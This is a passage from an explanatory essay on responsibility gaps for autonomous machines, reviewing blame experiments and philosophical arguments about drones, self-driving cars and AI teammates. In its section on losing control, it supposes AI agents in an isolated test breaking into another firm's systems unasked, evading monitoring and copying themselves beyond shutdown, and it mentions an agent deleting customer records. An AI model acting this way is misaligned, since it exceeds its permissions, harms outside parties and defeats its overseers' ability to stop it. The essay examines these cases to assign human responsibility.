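A strict retributivist could object to step 5. She wants guilty people to get the punishment they deserve, so if nobody is guilty, no deserved punishment is missing. Danaher accepts this but worries that disappointed people may punish someone who doesn't deserve it, lose trust in the courts or take revenge themselves. After Elaine Herzberg's death, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher also sees an opportunity for reformers who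 want the law to focus on reducing harm.

People who want someone to blame may be content to blame the machine. Danaher recalls the sitcom character Basil Fawlty, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Earlier experiments suggest that some people would react similarly to robots. In one, people blamed a delivery robot more if it was more autonomous, and less if it explained what it was doing. In another, people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. Danaher warns that a manufacturer could exploit these reactions by designing a robot to attract the blame the manufacturer deserves.

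### A bombing by a person or a machine

Kneer and Christen tested these reactions with Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Woods, an experienced human pilot, flew the aircraft in half of the versions, and EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions", flew it in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. Kneer and Christen asked about causal and moral responsibility separately to discourage people from confusing the two.

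Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they assigned moral responsibility differently. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Difference in moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
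| Human pilot rated above AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| General rated higher when the pilot was an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Pilot and general averaged, human pilot versus AI pilot (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

People blamed the AI less than the human pilot, but they did blame it. Its average blame rating was significantly above the midpoint of the scale overall, as well as in the United States and Germany separately, and did not differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to baulk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible.

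Kneer and Christen think the combined ratings support Danaher. If most people thought like Matthias and Sparrow, they would have rated both the general and the AI near the bottom of the scale. Instead, the average for the two was above the midpoint in every country and did not differ significantly from the average for the general and the human pilot. The experiment had a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one.

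Kneer and Christen also say that people partly excuse commanders who use autonomous systems, but this is true only if we compare the general who sends an AI with the human pilot who drops the bombs himself. Participants blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot. In another experiment that Kneer and Christen cite, superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine. The effect of delegating to a machine may depend on the task, or on whether researchers ask about responsibility or punishment.

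Danaher's first step is about punishment, but Kneer and Christen asked only about responsibility, and someone might give EMEX2 a 5 for responsibility without wanting it scrapped. Kneer and Christen suggest two reasons why people blame a machine. People may really believe it has bad intentions, or they may describe it as if it had intentions because that is an easy way to make sense of what it does.

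### An AI colleague at a bank

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer partnership than the one between the general and the distant aircraft. In it, a bank employee worked with either a human colleague or an AI system. The four experiments had 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants.

In each experiment, the pair processes loan applications and an audit finds that the team has made a mistake. Nothing in the story indicates which of the two made it. Some participants imagined being the employee, while others read about someone else. All participants then divided responsibility between the employee and the teammate on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was fully responsible.

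| Study | Mistake | Participant's position | Employee's share with an AI | Employee's share with a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Employee | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | Observer | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Loans too large to repay | Employee | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
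| 4 | Discrimination | Employee | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For falsified information, the summary table by Nyilasy and colleagues gives a difference of 14.2, but their statistical tests fit 13.2.)

The employee's share of the blame was larger with an AI teammate in every comparison, even when participants were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues had reason to be surprised, because people usually prefer to blame someone else and many distrust algorithms. Whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up their file numbers made no significant difference.

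A larger share of responsibility for the employee doesn't always mean that people blamed her more than the machine. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate still gave it slightly more than half. Because moving the slider towards the employee also moved it away from the AI, we can't tell whether people thought worse of her or merely thought the AI less capable of being responsible.

Participants also couldn't use the slider to blame the bank or the company that supplied the software, or to say that nobody was to blame. Nyilasy and colleagues say that an even split would have been correct, since participants had no reason to suspect either teammate. That makes sense for two people, but not for a person and a machine if machines can't be morally responsible. A participant who believed they can't had to either set the slider to 100 and blame an employee who might have done nothing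 wrong, or set it lower and assign some responsibility to a machine. The experiments therefore can't show whether people recognise a responsibility gap.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the employee more because she seems freer to act than the AI, which has to work within limits that others set. In the second study, they also asked participants to compare the teammates' autonomy on a similar slider. The employee scored about 71 when her teammate was an AI and 53 when it was a person. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, attributed 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility, or less than half, to this difference in autonomy.

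Even the 5.3 points are uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and the researchers never varied the AI's autonomy. Someone who had already decided to blame the employee might have rated her as autonomous to justify that decision. Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not make participants feel significantly more threatened in their self-worth. Participants credited the AI with less of a mind than a human colleague, but those ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

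All four studies used imagined mistakes at a bank, and the researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants also had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility in an online survey. An employee who could be fired for discrimination might be much less willing to do so.

### Machines that decide, advise or join a team

In an earlier study of cars, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver could be a person and the other a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. But here too, people blamed the machine less when both made errors. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore react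 too weakly to faults in automated cars.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied machines that only advise. Some of their 940 participants read about a driver who used an AI warning system, and others about a driver who used a simpler device without AI. Participants said that both were just tools, but they assigned part of the responsibility to the AI system and not to the simpler device. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one.

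The participants seem to have accepted that the AI was an instrument and still held it partly responsible, so calling machines instruments, as Köhler does, may not keep people from blaming them.

In both the bombing and bank experiments, when a machine replaced a person, part of the responsibility that person would have had went to the remaining human. Participants held the general more responsible when a machine replaced the human pilot, and they gave the employee a larger share of responsibility when a machine replaced the human colleague. The experiments share this result even though they seem to disagree, since one found that people blame machines and the other that they shift responsibility to humans.

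How much people blame the machine may depend on how much choice it seems to have. EMEX2 chose its own target, and people blamed it heavily. The AI at the bank was part of a team, which may have led people to ask who could overrule whom, and they probably assumed the employee could overrule the AI. A machine that only advises leaves the final decision to a person, so we expect people to blame it less than a machine that acts alone.

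This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it because they differ in setting, in the seriousness of the harm and in how participants could express blame. Kneer and Christen let people give high ratings to both the pilot and the general, while participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study could give one teammate more responsibility only by giving the other less. Nyilasy and colleagues leave it to future research to compare an AI that advises with one that helps to decide. Researchers could describe the same bad loan with the AI as adviser, teammate or sole decision-maker, and ask for separate ratings of the employee, the AI, the bank and the software company. They could also let participants answer that nobody was to blame.

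### What public judgement can show

Such experiments are good evidence about whom people are likely to blame, and companies could use the findings in opposite ways. A company that wants to protect its managers might describe its AI as an independent decision-maker, so that the public blames the machine. A bank might instead call the AI a teammate, and the employee working with it would become a moral crumple zone. She might even blame herself, as participants did when they imagined themselves in her place. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore advise organisations to state clearly who may overrule an AI and to keep records of what it recommends. An auditor could then check whether the employee had a chance to catch the mistake.

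Kneer and Christen distinguish two ways people can misplace blame. They may blame a programmer who took every reasonable precaution, or they may excuse a careless programmer because they blame the robot instead. The second mistake should worry even philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist, because the public may never ask Nyholm's five questions, even if asking them would always identify a responsible human.

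But no survey can establish step 4 of Danaher's argument, that nobody deserves the punishment. Whether the general deserves blame depends on what he knew and could control, so the answer would be the same whether every participant had given him a 1 or a 7. The ratings therefore can't settle the disagreement between Sparrow and Nyholm.

Public judgement would matter more on a definition from Da Silva, who says a responsibility gap arises when leading theories assign people less responsibility, or more, than "robust intuitions" suggest someone should have. What people think would then partly determine whether there is a gap. However, a first reaction to a short story is not necessarily robust. If people blame a robot more because it has a face, they are reacting to something that has no bearing on whether it is responsible. Researchers would have to test whether people's opinions stay the same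 when the robot looks different, or after they have thought about what it can understand.

People's reactions may also change as machines become more common. Danaher's warning about the courts assumes that people will keep wanting someone punished. Kneer and Christen think people might adapt, but could adapt too far and stop blaming those who deserve it. Someone who came to see deaths like Herzberg's as unavoidable might never ask why Uber's supervisors so rarely watched the videos of its operators.

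## Cases where a responsibility gap is argued to remain

If a machine kills someone and a thorough investigation finds no careless supervisor, ignored warning or impossible job, some philosophers would say there is a responsibility gap, while others would call the death an accident. In some disputed cases, nobody could stop or change the machine, so the control condition for responsibility seems to fail. In others, everyone took due care and nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the knowledge condition fails. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone has earned the credit for good outcomes.

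### When nobody can stop the machine

Nyholm allows that a genuine responsibility gap might open if people lost control of their machines. He thinks such machines need a separate theory, and that worries about them shouldn't shape our view of cars that we can stop and update. This protects his argument, but it makes it important to know when people have lost control of a machine.

It can be hard to say who is responsible for what machines do. Suppose an AI company tests the cybersecurity skills of hundreds of AI agents on computers that are supposed to be isolated. Many of the agents work together to break into another firm's systems, although nobody told them to. The company could end the test at any time, but it learns of the attack only a week later, when it traces the break-in to its own agents.

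Nyholm's questions lead quickly to the company, which set the task, ran the test and could have stopped it. But nobody learned from its monitoring what the agents were doing. Like the employee whose agent deleted customer records overnight, the company had the power to intervene but lacked the knowledge it needed to do so.

This is arguably both a loss of control and poor supervision. The agents did something nobody had asked them to do, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But as with the dog in the unfenced garden, losing control excuses the people in charge only if they took reasonable precautions.

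The company was testing its agents' skill in cybersecurity, so an attack on a real firm was an obvious danger and it had reason to take precautions. It may not have expected so many agents to cooperate, which would partly excuse it if a careful developer wouldn't have expected this either. The case looks more like a failure of supervision than a responsibility gap, although how serious the failure was depends on what a careful company would have done differently.

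The company might respond by pausing its tests until it has better safeguards. It would then be accepting forward-looking responsibility, which it can do without accepting blame for the attack.

If the agents copied themselves to computers around the world and nobody could shut them down, Matthias and Sparrow would probably excuse the company for what the agents did next, because they think a person is responsible only if she still has control after setting events in motion. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject this requirement. They imagine a man with epilepsy who has a seizure while driving and seriously injures a cyclist. He can't control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and decided to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that he is a candidate for punishment, whether or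 not anyone decides to punish him.

They say the same about a commander who uses an autonomous weapon. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers to show that there might be nobody to punish, but Lauwaert and Oimann draw the opposite lesson. They think most of us would hold an officer responsible if a child soldier he enlisted killed civilians. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon summarise a related argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that even if a commander has no control over a particular harm, she can control the risk of it by deciding whether to deploy the weapon.

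If this is right, being unable to stop a machine excuses the person who released it only if she couldn't have known it might escape her control. Nyholm's example of a robot that appears on a battlefield out of nowhere is different because nobody released it. Real machines have makers and users, so disputes about responsibility for them usually depend on what those people could have foreseen.

### When everyone took care

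Lauwaert and Oimann deny that a lack of control must create a responsibility gap, but they allow that there may be one when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. They don't require much foresight, though. The owner of a self-driving car can't know when or where it will crash, but she knows, or should know, that such cars sometimes hit cyclists. They think that by using the car anyway, she accepts that others may penalise her if it hits one.

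This makes too many people candidates for punishment. The man with epilepsy knew that driving was more dangerous for him than for most people, whereas the owner of a well-tested automated car may know that it drives more safely than she does. Everyone who drives an ordinary car also knows that cars sometimes kill cyclists, so by the same reasoning Kneer and Christen's driver, whose wheel came off despite regular checks, would be a candidate for punishment if it hit someone. Whether she deserves blame should depend on whether the risk was reasonable, not just on whether she knew about it.

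Köhler avoids this result by distinguishing recklessness with a dangerous, unpredictable machine from an accident with a reliable one, where the risk was small and everyone took due care. Many machines fall between these extremes, and people will disagree about whether their risks are acceptable. But that is a disagreement about whether someone is to blame. A responsibility gap exists only if no one is to blame when someone ought to be, and Köhler thinks no one ought to be to blame for such an accident.

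The best answer to Köhler is that a machine's wrongful choice is different from a brake failure. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a security expert who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. The team was watching a Taliban compound when the fighters sent out a small girl as a scout. She spotted the soldiers and radioed their position, and they had to flee under fire. Scharre says nobody on his team suggested shooting her, although the laws of war would have allowed it. Goetze asks us to imagine that armed drones had been there instead, classified the girl as a threat and killed her.

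In this example, the drones have worked properly, correctly identifying the girl as an enemy scout and staying within the law. Yet she seems to have been wronged, not just unlucky like the victim of a brake failure, because a soldier who shot her would have done something terrible. Nyholm's argument gives this answer some support. He thinks a responsibility gap requires an agent and not merely an unpredictable device, which would be hard to explain if an agent's harmful choice were morally no different from a mechanical fault.

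In Goetze's example, however, someone is probably to blame. If the designers knew that armies and militias use children as scouts, and built a weapon that considers only what is legal, they could have foreseen the girl's death. To find a gap, we have to change the example. Suppose the designers trained the drones not to shoot children and tested them in thousands of simulations without a failure. Suppose also that the commander had good evidence that the drones would kill far fewer civilians than her soldiers would, but one drone shoots the girl anyway.

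Köhler would call this an accident. He could point out that we would be just as horrified if a well-trained guard dog had killed her, but we would not infer that someone must be to blame. A soldier who shoots a child does wrong because he can understand why he shouldn't, so a drone without that understanding does not make a wrongful choice in the same sense, even if it fires in the same circumstances.

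A defender of gaps can argue, without claiming that a drone has a mind like a soldier's, that the army has given machines a decision that used to belong to people, so a kind of death that used to have a culprit no longer has one. This is true, but it doesn't follow that there should still be a culprit. If a building replaces a careless lift operator with an automatic lift, some deaths that would have been his fault may become accidents, and nobody would bring him back just to have someone to blame. The army does lose a deterrent, because a soldier who expects punishment for killing a child has an additional reason not to do it. It has to find another way to make its drones safe, and if it doesn't try, it is to blame for that.

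### Responsibility without blame

Even if the girl's death was an accident, her parents might expect someone from the army to come and speak to them. Philosophers who share this thought often begin with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him.

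Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver is "strictly" answerable for the death. On his account, a person who caused or contributed to a harm, and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, must answer for it even if she was not at fault. The driver might do so by explaining what happened, assuring the parents that he had been careful, and acknowledging his part in the death. Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, where being careful is no defence. The driver can escape blame by showing that he took due care, but he must still answer to the parents.

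Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it requires. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach but can't, he has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver took precautions to avoid hitting anyone, but they failed. Kiener thinks part of the next best thing is to answer to the parents, and that refusing would show them disrespect. He argues that this best explains how we judge such cases, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect anything about his judgement.

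If the lorry drives itself, many people may have to answer for the death. Kiener concludes that AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility where others see a gap, because software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and users all have duties to prevent crashes. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it and must answer for it.

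Kiener's emphasis on causes has an odd consequence in another version of the case, where a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. Carol has designed a backup system to protect against such failures, but it has a fault that would have made the car speed up anyway. Kiener thinks only Dan must answer, because the fault in Carol's system never caused anything. But the victim's family would have good reason to ask Carol why her system couldn't have saved him.

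Kiener recognises that having too many responsible people is also a problem. Making hundreds of people answer to one family is impractical, and he thinks singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The worry about singling people out seems exaggerated, since he also says that people who contributed more to a harm may have a stronger duty to answer for it, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. A company could also answer on behalf of its engineers, who may each know only part of what happened.

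A more serious objection is that all these answers may still leave nobody to blame. Kiener replies that there is a responsibility gap only if someone needs to be responsible and nobody is. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a gap. If victims can get explanations and assurances, and if we still blame people when an inquiry finds them at fault, Kiener doubts that we need anything more. Sparrow might say that we do, at least in war. A commander who tells survivors that she did her best has given them an answer, but she may have had little reason to fear punishment when she sent the machine. Yet if she took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to see what else that fear would have made her do.

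Goetze also asks people to respond to harm, but does not claim that they are to blame for it. When a small child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Scolding the child, as a stranger at the next table might, isn't enough. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement" and thinks it arises when the line between one person's agency and another's is unclear.

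According to Goetze, developers are entangled with an autonomous system because they choose its training data, decide what to reward and judge when its training is complete. If the system harms someone, they should take on some of the duties a culprit would have. If a drone killed a girl, for example, its developers might apologise, explain what happened, compensate her family and change the system. Goetze suggests that they might even give up their military contracts and campaign against such weapons.

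Goetze says that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, and that stronger entanglement creates stronger reasons to take responsibility. This implausibly implies that an engineer who loves her work would owe the girl's family more than a colleague who did the same work only to pay his rent. Goetze also argues that developers have professional duties because they are best placed to anticipate and correct a system's faults. That is a better reason because it applies equally to both engineers, but it is based on their job and would hold even if there were no uncertainty about where their agency ended.

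Some philosophers go further and claim that a person can make herself responsible simply by declaring that she is. David Enoch, for example, argues that Williams's driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can and should take responsibility. Kiener has similarly argued that a suitably placed person, such as a commander, could declare herself responsible for the harm autonomous weapons do. He says the strongest objection is that no one can create responsibility out of nothing. The commander can promise to compensate victims or to resign, but if she wasn't careless, her declaration can't make it true that she was.

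Kiener thinks strict answerability helps with this objection. If the commander was answerable all along, along with many others, her declaration doesn't have to create responsibility. It gives the victims permission to turn to her, so they no longer have to pick someone arbitrarily. But this only works if the right person volunteers. If the senior officers keep quiet and a junior operator comes forward, perhaps under pressure, the operator has consented to being a moral crumple zone.

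### Credit for good outcomes

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system to search for a new antibiotic, and it finds one that saves thousands of lives. The chemist set the goal, supervised the search and could have stopped it, so she seems to have led the team, but it is less clear that the discovery is her achievement. Danaher and Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that achievement helps make work meaningful, and that automation can create achievement gaps, in which people get valuable results without earning much credit for them.

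Supervising someone seems to support blame more than credit. If a parent sees her child swinging a rake near a neighbour and does nothing, she may be to blame when he hits someone. But if he rakes the leaves well, most of the praise is his. Similarly, if Vasquez had been watching the road in Tempe and the car had braked for Herzberg by itself, Vasquez would have been doing her job, but no one would have said she had saved a life. People can be to blame for things they fail to do, whereas credit usually requires effort or skill. This difference may be one reason for Nyholm's recent claim that gaps in praise and gaps in blame are not equally easy to fill.

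Goetze warns that developers may exploit uncertainty about responsibility by accepting praise for their systems while avoiding demands to put things right. Goetze thinks developers are entangled with both the good and the harm their systems do, so they may take some credit for the good, as people might praise the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger, but must also respond to the harm.

By this argument, a company can't consistently claim that a cure is its own work because it trained the system, and that a fatal mistake is entirely the system's doing. But it doesn't have to accept as much blame as credit. The company was trying to cure people and to avoid harming them, so it may deserve praise for a cure without deserving blame for an accident. The praise Goetze describes is also weaker than credit for an achievement, since a dog's owner may be proud when it rescues someone even though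 she didn't carry out the rescue herself.

An achievement gap, where no human deserves credit for a good outcome, is usually less troubling than a death for which nobody is responsible. When a chemist uses a machine to develop an antibiotic, patients are no worse off if no human deserves credit for it, but the chemist may have less to be proud of in her work. She might still have earned credit for something smaller, such as choosing a neglected disease or noticing that the machine's first proposal was toxic.

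### Gaps that people might welcome

Danaher, who had warned about retribution gaps, later argued that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. She might convince herself that the choice is easy, pass it to a colleague, or make it herself and live with the guilt. Passing it on only shifts the burden to the colleague. Danaher suggests that delegating such a choice to a machine could reduce this burden, but only if people accept that no one may be responsible for what the machine decides.

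People still have to decide what the machine should consider. Eurotransplant's software, for example, ranks patients by factors that people chose, such as age and waiting time. If a hospital instructs a machine to prefer younger patients, its managers have already made part of the tragic choice. The machine spares the doctor at the bedside the burden of choosing, which has some value, but the managers may feel that burden less than they should because they never meet the patients.

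Welcoming a gap could also hide mistakes. If the hospital had ignored advice to buy more ventilators, the choice between the two patients would have been avoidable, and the family of the patient who died should be able to find this out. Danaher's proposal is more attractive if it applies only to blame. People could agree not to blame the doctor or the managers for an unavoidable choice between two lives, but the hospital could still owe the family an explanation of how it chose. This would also fit Kiener's view.

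### Being responsible and holding people responsible

Oimann and Tollon think philosophers disagree about responsibility gaps partly because they disagree about what responsibility is. Before 1962, most philosophers assumed that we should establish whether a person is responsible, for example by asking whether she acted freely, before deciding whether to hold her responsible. That year, P. F. Strawson proposed the reverse in *Freedom and Resentment*. He argued that to be responsible is to be held responsible through attitudes such as resentment.

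Oimann and Tollon examine seven philosophers who have written about responsibility and machines, and sort them by which idea they treat as more basic:

| More basic idea | Believes in responsibility gaps | Doubts that there are gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible, which depends on capacities such as control | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding people responsible, which depends on social practices | None found | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

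Someone who thinks blame requires control will find a responsibility gap wherever nobody had enough control. Daniel Tigard, following Strawson, emphasises that people hold one another responsible in many ways and can change how they do it. Coeckelbergh stresses that people are responsible *to* others, including those whom a technology affects. Both treat a new machine as a reason to reconsider how people respond to harm, not as proof that responsibility has disappeared.

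The sorting is rough in places. Oimann and Tollon count Danaher among the doubters because a retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. But his argument about retribution assumes that often nobody deserves the punishment people want, and he welcomes responsibility gaps, which would make little sense if there were none. Steven Kraaijeveld is more clearly a doubter. He argues that there isn't even a retribution gap, because people's retributive intuitions are too unreliable to justify blaming anyone.

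Strawson's approach faces the objection that a whole society can be wrong about whom to blame. If most people began to blame small children, that would not make the children blameworthy. His followers usually reply that a response must also be fitting. But it is hard to explain why resentment of a small child is unfitting without mentioning what the child can't yet understand, and that brings back the capacities the approach was supposed to make less basic. Likewise, the answers of the participants who blamed an AI pilot for bombing surrendering soldiers are evidence about how people assign blame, but a follower of Strawson would still have to ask whether it is fitting to resent a machine. Oimann and Tollon suggest that hybrid theories, such as Michael McKenna's, might help the two sides talk to each other, because McKenna treats neither being responsible nor holding people responsible as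 more basic.

The distinction helps to explain why Sparrow and Coeckelbergh reach such different conclusions, but it is less helpful with the drone that passes every test and then shoots the girl. Sparrow and Köhler both start from what people could control and foresee, yet Sparrow would see a gap and Köhler an accident, because they disagree about whether her death calls for someone to blame. Kiener would want the army to answer to her parents, and Goetze would want the developers to apologise and change the drone. If the parents wanted a culprit, Kiener, Goetze and Sparrow could not name one, but Sparrow would tell them that the army should never have sent a weapon whose choices no one could be blamed for.
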